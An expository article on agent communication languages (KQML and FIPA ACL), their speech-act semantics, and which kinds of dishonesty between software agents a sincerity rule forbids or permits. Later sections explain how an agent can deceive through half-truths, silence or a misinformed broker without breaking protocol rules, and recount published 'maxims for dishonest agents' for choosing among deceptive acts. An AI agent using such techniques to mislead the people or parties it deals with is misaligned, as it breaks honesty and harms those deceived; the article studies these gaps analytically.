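# Agent communication languages and interaction protocols, and what their rules can do about dishonesty

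## What agent communication languages and interaction protocols are

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types, each with a stated meaning, that independently built software agents use to communicate with one another. An interaction protocol is a set of rules for which role in an exchange may send which message to whom, in what order, and when the exchange ends. The people who wrote these standards understood a software agent to be a program that runs over a long period on behalf of a person or firm and decides for itself what to do. Examples are a travel assistant looking for a hotel room and the hotel's booking program. The two may come from different companies and work for owners with opposed interests. They need a common language to deal with each other, but an agent can use that language to send false information as well as true.

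Programs usually exchange data over a network by remote procedure call. One program names a procedure in another and passes it some values, and the procedure runs. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) describe two ways that communication between agents differs from this. First, agents exchange propositions, rules and descriptions of actions, while procedure calls handle simple objects with no meaning attached. Second, an agent makes a request by describing the desired state of affairs, and the receiver chooses the procedure.

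A more important difference for honesty is that the receiver may refuse. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002), from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), the body behind the best-known of these languages, notes that an agent asked to stop an action is free to ignore the request. The only message type a compliant agent must implement is *not-understood*. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget of France Télécom, whose language FIPA later took as its model, had already explained that one agent can ask another whether something is true, and both can follow the language perfectly, without anything obliging the second agent to answer. They therefore proposed a separate rule of minimal cooperativeness, under which an agent that recognises another's intention adopts it unless it has an objection.

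A sender that cannot command the receiver has to give it reasons to act. The sender reports facts, makes offers and promises to do things, and the receiver uses these messages to decide whether to act. The sender would have little reason to lie if it could run a procedure directly on the receiver's machine, because it would not need to influence that decision.

### Speech acts

The message types come from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that speaking is a way of acting. Someone who says "I promise to come", for example, thereby makes a promise. John Searle developed this into a theory in *Speech Acts* (1969), with explicit conditions for different types of act. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) cites Searle's book as the source of the theory behind FIPA's message types. Three types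 of act are enough to begin with. An assertion puts something forward as true ("It is raining"). A request tries to get the hearer to do something ("Deliver this crate"). A promise commits the speaker to doing something ("I will deliver the crate by five").

Searle tied assertion to belief, request to desire and promise to intention, so each act can be insincere in its own way. A speaker can assert what it does not believe, request what it does not want, or promise what it does not intend to do. The act still takes place in each case. Austin distinguished "misfires", in which the act does not take place, such as a wedding conducted by someone with no authority to marry people, from "abuses", in which it takes place insincerely, such as a false promise. A false promise can deceive people because it still counts as a promise. Similarly, a program can receive a well-formed message whether or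 not anything in the sender corresponds to it.

A message treated as an action is called a communicative act, and the label for its type is called the performative. Austin used "performative" for utterances that succeed just because the speaker makes them, such as "I hereby request you to turn on the computer". Labrou and colleagues report the objection that many message types don't work that way, but say they keep the word for historical reasons. FIPA calls the messages communicative acts and uses "performative" as the name of a field.

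FIPA's library contains 22 acts, and Poslad observes that most of them are assertions or requests of some kind. None is a promise as such. The closest is *agree*, which FIPA defines as informing the receiver that the sender intends to perform the action, possibly once some condition holds. Under this definition, *agree* reports the sender's present intention, so an agent that agrees in good faith and changes its mind an hour later has said nothing false, though most customers would say it broke its word.

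### One message, field by field

In the message below, a shop's agent asks a courier's agent to move a crate. The message adapts a delivery request from FIPA's library, using invented names and adding three fields.

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shop)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name courier))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name courier)
              (deliver crate7 dock3)))"
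  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology parcel-delivery
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id shop-0042
  :reply-by 20021203T170000000Z)
```

The word `request` is the performative. In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) makes the performative the only mandatory field, though it expects most messages to also have a sender, a receiver and content. The `sender` and `receiver` fields name the agents, but a sender that wants to stay anonymous may leave its name out. A message may also go to several receivers, and the sender then means it for each of them.

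`content` describes what the act is about, here the action of delivering crate 7 to dock 3. `language` names the formal notation of the content, here SL, the logical language that FIPA also uses to define its acts. Some of FIPA's own examples use the programming language Prolog instead. `ontology` names the shared vocabulary that defines what `crate7` and `dock3` stand for. Agents that already share such a vocabulary can omit `ontology`. FIPA warns that the receiver interprets the content, and that an expression may refer to one thing for the sender and another for the receiver. Two agents could therefore agree on "the usual price" with different prices in mind, without either saying anything it believed to be false.

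The remaining fields place the message in an exchange. `protocol` names the interaction protocol the sender is following. The field is optional, though FIPA warns developers that doing without a protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking", because the agent would then have to work out every step from the meanings of the messages alone. `conversation-id` is a globally unique label for the exchange, which lets an agent keep several conversations apart and reason over the records of old ones. `reply-by` gives the latest time, on the sender's clock, by which the sender would like the next message, not a deadline for the whole exchange. Implementers could easily miss such details, and FIPA seems to have missed one itself. The message-structure standard requires whoever starts a protocol to supply a `conversation-id`, but the delivery request in the act library, a standard of the same date,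 names a protocol and omits that field.

Four more fields cover how the content is encoded, where to send replies, and how replies are matched to earlier messages. Developers may add their own fields with names that begin with `X-`, to which FIPA attaches no meaning. None of the thirteen standard fields is for evidence, so the shop's agent could send exactly the same text if it had no crate.

### From KQML to FIPA

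KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first of these languages to spread beyond its developers. It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, by Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, describes the programme as aimed at large knowledge bases that people could share and reuse. A KQML message looks much like the one above. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent called joe sends a stock server an *ask-one* about the price of IBM shares and gets back a *tell* with the figure 14. KQML's designers left the list of performatives open. An agent might handle only one or two, and any group of developers could add more if its members agreed on what the new ones meant, so dialects multiplied. After eight years of use, Labrou and colleagues, one of whom had helped design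 the language, conceded that different KQML implementations generally could not work together, that no recognised body had sanctioned a fixed specification, and that nobody had settled what the messages meant. They thought the implementations failed to interoperate mainly because no research group had much to gain from making its agents talk to another group's.

FIPA was an attempt to supply the missing authority. *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) dates the idea to December 1995 and reports that representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva on 5 September 1996. France Télécom answered FIPA's call for proposals with Arcol, a language with a small set of basic acts, each defined in formal logic. FIPA adopted Arcol's approach and its definition of *inform*. The act library became a full standard on 3 December 2002. Researchers took it up more readily than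 businesses did. Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications in an internet survey of 2003, and one test network connected nearly 150 separate multi-agent systems. Yet by 2007 he judged that widespread deployment was still some time off, and of five open-source toolkits only one, JADE, was still active. FIPA had become a standards activity of the engineering association IEEE in 2005. The subject has come back with agents built on language models, which developers connect through new protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). These agents can write to each other in ordinary prose, and a program that receives a message from another firm's agent again has to decide how to treat it.

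### Meaning, order and incentive

Rules for agent communication can govern what a message means, when an agent may send it, or what the agent could gain by sending it.

Rules on meaning specify what an agent does by sending a given message and what ought to be true of the agent when it sends it. Without them, it is hard even to say that a message is false. For example, KQML's early specification explained *deny* in a sentence or two of English. Sadek and colleagues repeat a question that the logicians Cohen and Levesque had raised about it: if an agent denies an earlier *tell*, does it mean that it never sent the *tell*, or that it does not believe what the *tell* said? An agent could be lying on one reading and honest on the other. FIPA addressed this by defining each act by conditions on the sender's beliefs and intentions, so that an agent properly informs another only of what it believes.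 Labrou and colleagues allow that a program's beliefs and intentions may be just a useful way to view the system from outside, or may correspond to structures that the program actually contains.

A very unhelpful agent can satisfy a rule of this sort. Sadek and colleagues describe a travel assistant that asks a hotel's agent for a double room with a bathtub and satellite television for under 300 francs. No such room is free, so the hotel's agent replies with a zero. The reply is true, but it leaves the assistant to try up to nine combinations of bathroom and television, each of which will also return zero, because every double room in the hotel costs 350 francs or more. France Télécom proposed an additional protocol in which the hotel's agent would volunteer which parts of the request it could not meet.

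Rules on order constrain the sequence of messages and place no conditions on the sender's beliefs. Under FIPA's *Request Interaction Protocol* (2002), the courier must either refuse the shop's request or agree to it, though a quick job may need no explicit agreement. Once the request is agreed, the courier must report either a *failure* or that the job is done. Designers disagreed about how much of a conversation such protocols should fix in advance. Sadek and colleagues considered the lack of predetermined interaction patterns a strength of their technology, since a rational agent could work out each reply from the meaning of the message it had received. FIPA later standardised fixed protocols for requests, auctions and calls for bids, among others. Poslad writes that system designers can let the meanings of single messages determine the conversation or let the conversation partly determine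 what the messages mean, and he reports that practitioners do both.

Incentives are a separate matter. Suppose the shop asks several couriers for a price, hires the cheapest, and pays it what it quoted. A courier whose costs are 6 euros has reason to quote 9 if it expects its rivals to quote 10. The messages pass in the same order whatever price it quotes. The inflated quote is worth sending because of how the shop sets the payment, and the designer of the exchange can change that.

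A dishonest message can break one of these rules while following another. The courier's agent answers the shop with *agree* but has no intention of delivering anything. By FIPA's definition it has broken the rule on meaning, because *agree* reports an intention the agent doesn't have. But it has followed the rule on order, because the protocol allows *agree* at that point, and a program that checked the messages against the protocol would find nothing wrong. If the agent later reports the job as done while the crate is still in the shop, that message also follows the rule on order. Whether the agent gains from lying depends on what happens when the shop finds out, which may be a penalty, a loss of future business, or nothing.

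The question is which of these rules can stop one agent from deceiving another, and which kinds of deception each leaves open. FIPA did not try to answer it. Its definitions describe a sincere sender. In a footnote, FIPA grants that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it places such cases beyond the scope of the specification. Poslad thinks designers assume sincerity because it makes cooperative systems easier to build, and he calls the assumption unrealistic for electronic commerce. The assumption is awkward for a standard meant to let agents from different firms do business with each other, because those agents have the most to gain from lying.

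## What FIPA's standard requires of an agent that speaks

FIPA's definitions go back to attempts in the 1980s to explain conversation as a form of planning. On this view an agent speaks, as it does anything else, because it wants something and expects the action to help. In *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, Cohen and Levesque (1988) derived Searle's conditions for requesting from a formal theory of rational action. They concluded that a theory of communication does not need requests as a basic ingredient, and that a hearer can respond sensibly without first classifying what it heard as a request. Their theory also separates true requests from insincere or non-serious imperatives. Their earlier paper, *Speech Acts and Rationality*, mentions a similar treatment of questions, which separates real questions from rhetorical ones and from those teachers ask students.

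Sadek developed a similar logic in his 1991 doctoral thesis at Rennes. ISCA Archive's *2nd VENACO Workshop* (1991) lists his paper "Dialogue acts are rational plans" on the programme of a workshop in Maratea that September. France Télécom implemented the theory in a program called ARTIMIS, in which an inference engine applied the axioms directly, and demonstrated it on a telephone directory of voice services. FIPA then adopted the axioms into its standard almost unchanged. It requires less of programmers than France Télécom did, since it lets an agent's goals and intentions be stored in explicit data structures or left implicit in the code of a simple Java program.

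### Belief, uncertainty, desire and intention

Let i and j be two agents and φ any statement. The definitions use four operators:

- `B_i φ`: i believes φ.
- `U_i φ`: i is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely than not.
- `C_i φ`: i desires that φ hold now.
- `I_i φ`: i intends to bring φ about.

The first three are basic. An intention is a persistent goal that the agent must also act on. The agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has reached the goal or never will.

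Belief follows a standard logic called KD45. An agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and it never believes both φ and its negation ¬φ. It may be wrong about the world, but it is always right about its own beliefs. FIPA extends this self-knowledge to all of an agent's attitudes, so an agent intends something exactly when it believes that it intends it.

The formulas use four abbreviations. `Bif_i φ` means that agent i believes φ or believes ¬φ. `Uif_i φ` means that i leans towards φ or towards ¬φ. `Done(a)` means that action a has just taken place, and `Feasible(a)` means that a can take place.

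### The four basic acts

Each act has a feasibility precondition (FP), which must hold before an agent may perform it, and a rational effect (RE), the result for which an agent chooses it. For *inform* they are:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
   RE:  B_j φ
```

The first half of the precondition is the sincerity condition, which requires i to believe what it tells j. The second half concerns relevance and rules out the act if i believes that j already has a view on φ, firm or tentative. i does not have to find out what j thinks. The rational effect is that j believes φ, but i cannot assume that this will happen.

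FIPA classifies the sincerity condition as an "ability precondition", so an agent that tries to inform somebody of φ without believing φ is attempting something it is unable to do, rather than breaking a rule.

When i thinks that j already has a view, one of two other acts takes the place of *inform*:

```
<i, confirm(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ ∧ B_i U_j φ
   RE:  B_j φ

<i, disconfirm(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i(U_j φ ∨ B_j φ)
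   RE:  B_j ¬φ
```

An agent confirms what it thinks the receiver half believes. It disconfirms what it thinks the receiver wrongly believes or suspects, for example by telling it that a shark is not a mammal. Sadek and colleagues adjusted the preconditions so that at most one of the three acts, inform, confirm and disconfirm, fits any situation.

The fourth basic act is *request*:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
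   FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
   RE:  Done(a)
```

Its first clause includes the preconditions of the action a that concern i's own state of mind. The second requires i to believe that j is the one who would perform a, and the third requires i not to believe that j already intends to. Annex A of the same document prints a different third clause, `B_i ¬PG_j Done(a)`, under which i must believe that j does not have the action as a persistent goal. A shop that has no idea whether the courier already plans to collect a crate may send the request under the first version but not under the second. FIPA makes both versions binding and states that the annex adds nothing new, so the difference looks like an oversight.

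FIPA builds the other eighteen acts in its library from these four, and the sincerity condition carries over to them. A *refuse*, for example, includes an *inform* that gives the reason, so a courier that turns down a job and says it has no van free must believe that this is true.

### Five properties of a rational agent

The definitions alone don't determine when an agent will speak or what a listener will conclude. Annex A adds five properties for that, all of them from France Télécom's proposal. The first three concern an agent that is deciding what to do:

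```
Property 1:  I_i p  ⇒  I_i Done(a_1 | ... | a_n)
Property 2:  I_i Done(a)  ⇒  B_i Feasible(a) ∨ I_i B_i Feasible(a)
Property 3:  I_i Done(a)  ⇒  I_i RE(a)
```

Under Property 1, an agent that intends p also intends that one of the acts a_1 to a_n take place. These acts all have p as their rational effect, and the upright bar means "or". The property applies only if the agent knows which act it is dealing with and does not want it to be impossible, a condition that uses the operator C.

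Under Property 2, an agent that intends an act either believes that the act can take place or sets out to reach a point where it believes so. Under Property 3, an agent that intends a communicative act also intends the act's rational effect. The precondition of *inform* does not require i to want j to believe φ, so Property 3 adds that requirement. This is a strong assumption, since it does not hold for a firm that sends out a safety warning only so that it can later prove it sent one.

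The last two properties concern an agent that observes an act. Here i is the observer and j the agent that acted:

```
Property 4:  B_i(Done(a) ∧ Agent(j, a)  ⇒  I_j RE(a))
Property 5:  B_i(Done(a)  ⇒  FP(a))
```

Under Property 4, the observer believes that whoever performs an act intends its rational effect. Under Property 5, the observer believes that the act's preconditions hold, except those that refer to time. Sadek and colleagues wrote that an observer "has to come to believe" this. FIPA softened the wording to say that the observer is entitled to believe it, but kept the formula, which still requires the observer to believe it.

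### An honest answer

In FIPA's own example, Harry is planning a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. The five properties let a reader follow the exchange step by step.

Harry intends `Bif_harry rain`, meaning he intends to know whether it is raining. He will know if Sally informs him that it is or that it isn't, so by Property 1 he intends that she do one or the other. Property 2 also requires him to believe that she can, and he does, because he thinks she knows the weather. He can't perform her act for her, but the rational effect of a request is that the requested act takes place, so by Property 1 he also intends to ask her. FIPA calls this kind of request *query-if*. Its precondition is that Harry has no view about the rain, even a tentative one, and does not believe that Sally already intends to tell him. Both parts hold, so he sends the question.

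Sally concludes from the question that Harry intends her to tell him (Property 4) and that he doesn't know (Property 5). Neither conclusion obliges her to reply, but suppose she follows France Télécom's rule of minimal cooperativeness. She believes that it is raining and has no reason to think that Harry has a view, so the precondition of *inform* holds and she tells him.

Harry now believes that Sally intends him to believe it is raining (Property 4) and that she believes it herself (Property 5), written `B_harry B_sally rain`. Under FIPA's standard, whether he also comes to believe it is raining (`B_harry rain`) depends on his trust in Sally's sincerity and reliability.

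### A lie

Suppose instead that it is dry, and Sally knows this but doesn't want the barbecue to happen. She sends Harry the same message. He reasons as before and again reaches `B_harry B_sally rain`, but this belief is now false. The logic allows agents to have false beliefs.

FIPA's standard does not allow for Sally, because Property 5 covers every observer and Sally observes her own message. FIPA does not draw the conclusion that follows, but we can derive it from the text of the standard in a few steps. Let a be Sally's act of informing Harry that it is raining.

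1. Sally knows what she has just done: `B_sally Done(a)`.
2. Property 5, with Sally as the observer, gives `B_sally(Done(a) ⇒ B_sally rain)`.
3. She believes what follows from her beliefs, so `B_sally B_sally rain`.
4. She is right about her own beliefs, so `B_sally rain`.
5. But she believes that it is dry, `B_sally ¬rain`, and no agent believes both.

So no consistent agent can knowingly perform an insincere *inform*. The argument needs two premises that FIPA does not state. The first is step 1. Cohen and Levesque had already included in their own logic the explicit principle that agents know what they have done, and an agent could hardly plan a conversation without knowing what it had just said. The second is that Sally's view of the weather stays the same while she speaks. Property 5 concerns the moment just after the act, so without this premise we would conclude that telling the lie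 had convinced her of it.

The lie already causes a problem at the planning stage. Sally intends Harry to believe that it is raining, and *inform* has that effect, so Property 1 leads her towards it. Property 2 then requires her either to believe that she can perform the act, which requires believing that it is raining, or to intend to come to believe that she can. Read literally, these properties imply that an agent that wants to deceive somebody about the rain will try to become convinced that it is raining.

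Property 4 likewise rules out insincere requests. An agent that knowingly requests something believes it intends that thing to happen, and therefore does intend it.

One could reply that Sally never performed an *inform*, because she lacked the required belief and only sent a string of text with the word `inform` at the front. This fits FIPA's wording about ability and removes the contradiction by making step 1 false. It also makes every lie a misfire, in Austin's terms, rather than an abuse. But it doesn't help Harry, who receives the same text either way and takes it for an *inform*.

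FIPA's theory therefore assumes that agents don't lie, and it offers no help in detecting lies. Harry's trust was supposed to cover both Sally's sincerity and her reliability, but Property 5 already settles whether she is sincere, so he can doubt only whether she is right. He also can't easily test her honesty. A natural way would be to ask her something he already knows, but the precondition of *query-if* forbids that. FIPA left for later work the separate problem of whether an outsider could establish that an agent meets the sincerity condition.

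A theory of this type can allow for liars. In *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, Cohen and Levesque treat the hearer's inference as a default, so someone who hears a declarative sentence concludes that the speaker believes it unless he has beliefs to the contrary. If Sally says it is raining and Harry suspects her of lying, he does not conclude that she believes it. He may still conclude that she thinks she has fooled him, and the default can hold or fail separately at each further level of beliefs about the other's beliefs. The theory defines lying as asserting something while believing it to be false. This definition explains why nobody can lie by saying "I lie to you that the door is open". To assert something is to try to make it public that one believes it. If the hearer takes the sentence at face value, he learns that the speaker does not believe the door is open,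 so the attempt fails. It also fails if he doesn't take the sentence at face value.

Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, take a middle course by stating sincerity as a separate assumption. They assume that whenever an agent wants another to believe something, it wants the other to know it, which is possible only if it is true. If this assumption holds and the network works, two agents that both know an assertion has occurred can both conclude that the speaker believed it. They note in a footnote that one can also model situations in which the assumption does not hold. Removing it leaves their definitions of asserting and requesting unchanged. The same change to FIPA's standard would require rewriting Property 5 and the precondition of every act that asserts something, and nearly all of the standard's acts do.

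### Doing business under these rules

The second half of the precondition of *inform* causes trouble for honest agents. Suppose a buyer and a seller have settled on a price of $5, and the seller wants to repeat the figure before closing the deal. The seller cannot inform the buyer of the price, because it believes that the buyer already believes the price is $5. It cannot confirm the price, because it doesn't think the buyer is in any doubt, and it cannot disconfirm it, because the price is $5. The seller can't even inform the buyer that it regards the price as settled if it thinks the buyer knows this too.

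FIPA's reason for the restriction is that a rational agent cannot intend to bring about something it believes is already the case. This reasoning is plausible but limited. People repeat an agreed price to catch misunderstandings and to have it on record, but under Property 3, the only purpose of an *inform* is to change what the receiver believes.

The sincerity condition fits commerce badly too, as Poslad observed, though it permits some bluffing. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent offers fifty boxes of plums for $5. By sending a *propose*, the seller in effect says that it will intend the sale once the buyer wants it on those terms, so the offer is sincere even if the seller would have taken $4. A buyer that rejects an offer, however, must give a reason that it believes, so it breaks the rule if it says $5 is too much when it would gladly pay $5. In a note under *accept-proposal*, marked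 for future extension, FIPA acknowledged that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids.

One defence of these rules is that their authors wrote them for agents that cooperate. Sadek and colleagues designed ARTIMIS mainly for interactive services in which a program helps a caller find something. A directory service has no motive to lie to its callers, and telling them what they already know wastes their time. This argument justifies France Télécom's design better than it justifies FIPA's decision to offer the same rules to competing firms.

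### Must a messenger believe the message?

Agents often pass messages through a broker, so a sincerity rule must specify whose belief it applies to. With FIPA's *proxy* act, an agent asks the receiver to find agents that fit a description and send them an enclosed message. For example, a courier might ask a broker to inform the customers waiting at dock 3 that their crate has arrived.

Under FIPA's definition, the broker performs the *inform* itself, with its own name in the `sender` field, so the precondition applies to the broker. It must believe that the crate has arrived before it passes the message on, and it cannot relay the message if it has no belief either way. FIPA calls this strong proxying.

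FIPA also sketches an alternative, weak proxying, for messengers that do not want to vouch for what they carry. The broker then informs the customers only that the courier intends to inform them of the crate's arrival:

```
<j, inform(y, I_i Done(<i, inform(y, ψ)>))>
```

Here i is the courier, j the broker, y a customer and ψ the statement that the crate has arrived. The broker has to believe something about the courier's intentions but need not believe anything about the crate. A customer who trusts the report can work out what the courier thinks because, by Property 2, an agent intends to inform somebody of ψ only if it believes ψ or is trying to come to believe it.

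Strong proxying has a gap that FIPA does not mention. To send the *proxy* message, the courier must want the broker to speak to the customers. It must also believe that the broker is able to do so, and therefore that the broker believes the crate has arrived, but the courier need not believe this itself. If the broker has misread a delivery schedule and the courier knows it, the courier can have the customers told something false without either agent breaking a rule, because the broker believes what it says and the courier has reported only its wish that the broker speak.

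Another act, *propagate*, does not have this gap. It passes a message along a chain of agents, and the sender performs the enclosed act towards the next agent before asking that agent to forward the message. The courier would itself have to inform the broker that the crate had arrived, which it may do only if it believes this is true.

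## Which kinds of dishonesty a sincerity rule forbids and which it permits

A courier that lets a misinformed broker speak for it can deceive its customers without telling them anything it disbelieves, and a seller can do much the same without a broker. To work out which kinds of dishonesty the sincerity condition excludes, we can compare it with precise definitions. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines lies, bullshit, withholding information and half-truths in a logic close to the one behind FIPA's standard. The paper's logic has operators for belief and intention, and belief obeys the same KD45 rules as in FIPA's. Another operator, written `Com_ij φ` below, means that agent i communicates φ to agent j, in words or by any other means.

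```
Lie:          Com_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ

Bullshit:     Com_ij φ ∧ ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i ¬φ

Withholding:  ¬Com_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i ¬B_j φ

Half-truth:   Com_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i B_j φ
              ∧ B_i ¬ψ ∧ ¬Com_ij ¬ψ ∧ I_i B_j ψ
              ∧ ¬B_i B_j ψ ∧ B_i B_j(φ ⇒ ψ)
```

Suppose i is selling a used van to j. The van passed its inspection in March, and its gearbox began to fail in May. The seller can inform the buyer of something only if the seller believes it (`B_i φ`) and does not believe that the buyer already has a view on it.

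### Lies and bullshit

The seller lies if it knows the gearbox is faulty, tells the buyer that the gearbox is sound (φ), and wants the buyer to believe this. The lie breaks the sincerity condition because the seller believes ¬φ and so does not believe φ.

A statement doesn't have to be false to be a lie under this definition. A seller that calls the gearbox sound while wrongly thinking it is failing is also lying. Philosophers disagree about this. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn leaves open whether a lie must be false and whether a liar must intend to deceive, but reports wide agreement that a liar asserts something it disbelieves. The dispute doesn't matter here, because the sincerity condition tests only for the part most philosophers agree on.

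A liar also might not expect the hearer to believe the statement. In an example that Sakama and colleagues borrow, a crime boss tells one of his men, whom he has found out to be an undercover FBI agent, that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't hope that the agent will believe this, but he wants the agent to think that he, the boss, believes it. The logic defines such lies separately, with the intention `I_i B_j B_i φ`, but it still requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false (`B_i ¬φ`), so they break the sincerity condition too. Mixing a lie with a truth also breaks the condition, because a seller that says "the van is white and the gearbox is sound" must believe both parts.

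Sakama and colleagues use "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for a statement that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves. The seller bullshits by calling the gearbox sound to help the sale without ever having looked at it. This also breaks the sincerity condition, which requires the speaker to believe the statement. The seller may not care what the buyer concludes. Similarly, a financial consultant who charges by the hour can recommend shares without knowing or caring whether they are a good investment, as long as the client takes the advice for expertise.

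The condition is stricter here than everyday honesty. A seller that thinks the gearbox is probably sound has the attitude `U_i φ` and not `B_i φ`, so it is not allowed to inform the buyer that the gearbox is sound. It may inform the buyer that it thinks so, since an agent is always right about its own attitudes. Sakama and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. The proof carries over to intentions, so an *agree*, which reports an intention, can only be sincere or a lie. In real life, however, people often agree to things without knowing whether they will do them.

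In this logic, every statement that the speaker wants the hearer to believe is either sincere, a lie, or intentional bullshit, and these categories don't overlap. If agents obeyed the sincerity condition, they would make only the sincere statements of these three kinds.

### Half-truths

Some sincere statements are meant to deceive. The seller knows the gearbox is failing and informs the buyer that the van passed its inspection in March. It believes the van passed and wants the buyer to believe it too. It also expects the buyer to infer that the gearbox is sound, and says nothing to prevent that. Sakama and colleagues give the example of John, who tells his girlfriend he has a permanent job, hoping she will marry him, but leaves out that his employer is nearly bankrupt.

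The seller's statement meets the sincerity condition by definition. It also meets most of the relevance condition, because the seller doesn't think the buyer already knows about the inspection. The seller believes that the buyer would infer from the inspection that the gearbox is sound, so if it thought the buyer knew about the inspection, it would have to think the buyer had already drawn that conclusion. The last line of the definition rules this out. The seller might still suspect that the buyer doubts the inspection took place, in which case it would use *confirm* or *disconfirm*, which have the same sincerity condition.

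The other parts of FIPA's theory don't help the buyer either. The buyer concludes from Properties 4 and 5 that the seller wants it to believe the van passed inspection in March, and that the seller believes this too. Both conclusions are true. The false belief comes from the buyer's assumption that a van that passed in March is still sound.

Poslad objected that agents in electronic commerce will not always obey the sincerity condition. Half-truths are a separate problem because they remain possible even when every agent is sincere.

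The table applies both halves of the precondition to a buyer that has no view yet.

| Act | What the seller does | Sincerity: `B_i φ` | Relevance: `¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)` | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Says the gearbox is sound, believing that it is failing | Broken | Met | No |
| Bullshit | Says the gearbox is sound, with no belief about it | Broken | Met | No |
| Half-truth | Says the van passed in March, so that the buyer infers a sound gearbox | Met | Met | Yes |
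| Withholding | Says nothing about the gearbox | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |

### Silence and refusal

A seller withholds information if it believes the gearbox is failing and says nothing about it so that the buyer won't find out. This doesn't break the sincerity rule, because the rule sets preconditions only for sending a message, and the seller sends none. Even if the buyer asks, FIPA's standard doesn't require the seller to answer.

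The seller could also answer with a *refuse*, but the standard is unclear about whether this would be honest. In its definition of *inform-if*, the act of telling someone whether a statement is true, FIPA says that an agent will send a *refuse* if it does not know the answer or is unwilling to let the other party know it. But the formal precondition of *refuse* requires the agent to believe that the act it is refusing is not feasible, and a seller that knows about the gearbox could inform the buyer of it. Unless unwillingness makes an act infeasible, the seller breaks a rule by refusing, though it would break none by keeping quiet. A seller that refuses needn't reveal much, since it may give the constant `true` as its reason.

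The philosopher Paul Grice proposed maxims for cooperative conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. FIPA states that its relevance preconditions correspond to this maxim and to Grice's maxim of relevance, but they cover only part of the first. The precondition of *inform* stops an agent from telling others what they already know. It doesn't make the agent give enough information, and Sakama and colleagues point out that withholding and half-truths violate that part of the maxim. A precondition can only limit the messages an agent sends, so requiring the seller to speak takes a different kind of rule. Sakama and colleagues consider withholding immoral if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information, but they admit that their logic cannot express any of the three.

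Where such a rule exists and everyone knows it, silence can amount to a lie. Van Ditmarsch (2011) takes this view in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, though some philosophers hold that an omission is never a lie. His example is a logic puzzle in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own, and those who work out that they are muddy must step forward. A child who knows she is muddy but stays where she is misleads the others, because they infer that she doesn't know. Similarly, if a marketplace required sellers to report every known fault before a sale, a silent seller would be telling the buyer that it knew of none. `Com_ij` covers communication by any means, so the definition of a lie above would apply to this silence.

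### Which dishonest act to choose

Sakama and colleagues rank the four acts in a set of maxims for dishonest agents. An agent should not lie if bullshit would achieve its objective, should do neither if withholding would, and should do none of these if a half-truth would. They give both moral and selfish reasons for this order, such as a lighter punishment for an agent that gets caught. If agents follow the maxims, others can also use the ranking to judge how far to trust them. For example, a seller caught lying can be expected to commit any of the four acts, while one caught in a half-truth may still be unwilling to lie.

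The sincerity condition forbids lies and bullshit but permits half-truths and silence, and the maxims recommend the half-truth over silence. A dishonest seller that follows both the condition and the maxims will therefore tell the buyer about the inspection. This is probably no better for the buyer than silence, because the maxims are for choosing between acts that would achieve the same objective, and the buyer overpays for the van in either case.

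Half-truths demand more of the seller than lies do, because the seller has to predict what the buyer will infer, and further true information can undo that inference. For example, if the buyer asked whether anything had broken since March, the seller would have to admit the fault, lie, refuse to answer or say nothing, and a careful buyer would draw conclusions from a refusal.

### What a lie does to the hearer

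All four definitions depend only on the speaker, but whether the buyer is deceived depends on how it handles what it hears. Van Ditmarsch models announcements as actions that change the hearer's beliefs. He classifies them by what the speaker believes, not what it intends. An announcement of p is truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if it believes ¬p, and a bluff if it believes neither. Bluffing is close to what the definitions above call bullshit.

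If the buyer knows nothing about the gearbox, the lie simply works. Suppose instead that the buyer's mechanic has already reported that the gearbox is failing, and the seller says that it is sound. There are three ways for the buyer to respond:

- A credulous buyer adds the new belief to the old one and ends up with a contradiction. In this logic, an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything, including that the van can fly. FIPA's logic does not allow for such a buyer.
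- A sceptical buyer accepts only what is consistent with its beliefs. It continues to believe the mechanic and has to decide whether the seller is mistaken, bluffing or lying.
- A belief-revising buyer drops the mechanic's report and believes the seller.

The sceptical buyer seems the most sensible of the three, but under FIPA's Property 5 it could only conclude that the seller is mistaken. The belief-revising buyer avoids contradiction but is easy to exploit. Van Ditmarsch describes a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying* in which a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk he has $800. She sees the true figure on her screen but decides the system must be wrong and pays him.

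None of these policies protects a buyer against a half-truth, which counts as a truthful announcement. Without a mechanic's report, even a sceptical buyer has no reason to reject the news about the inspection.

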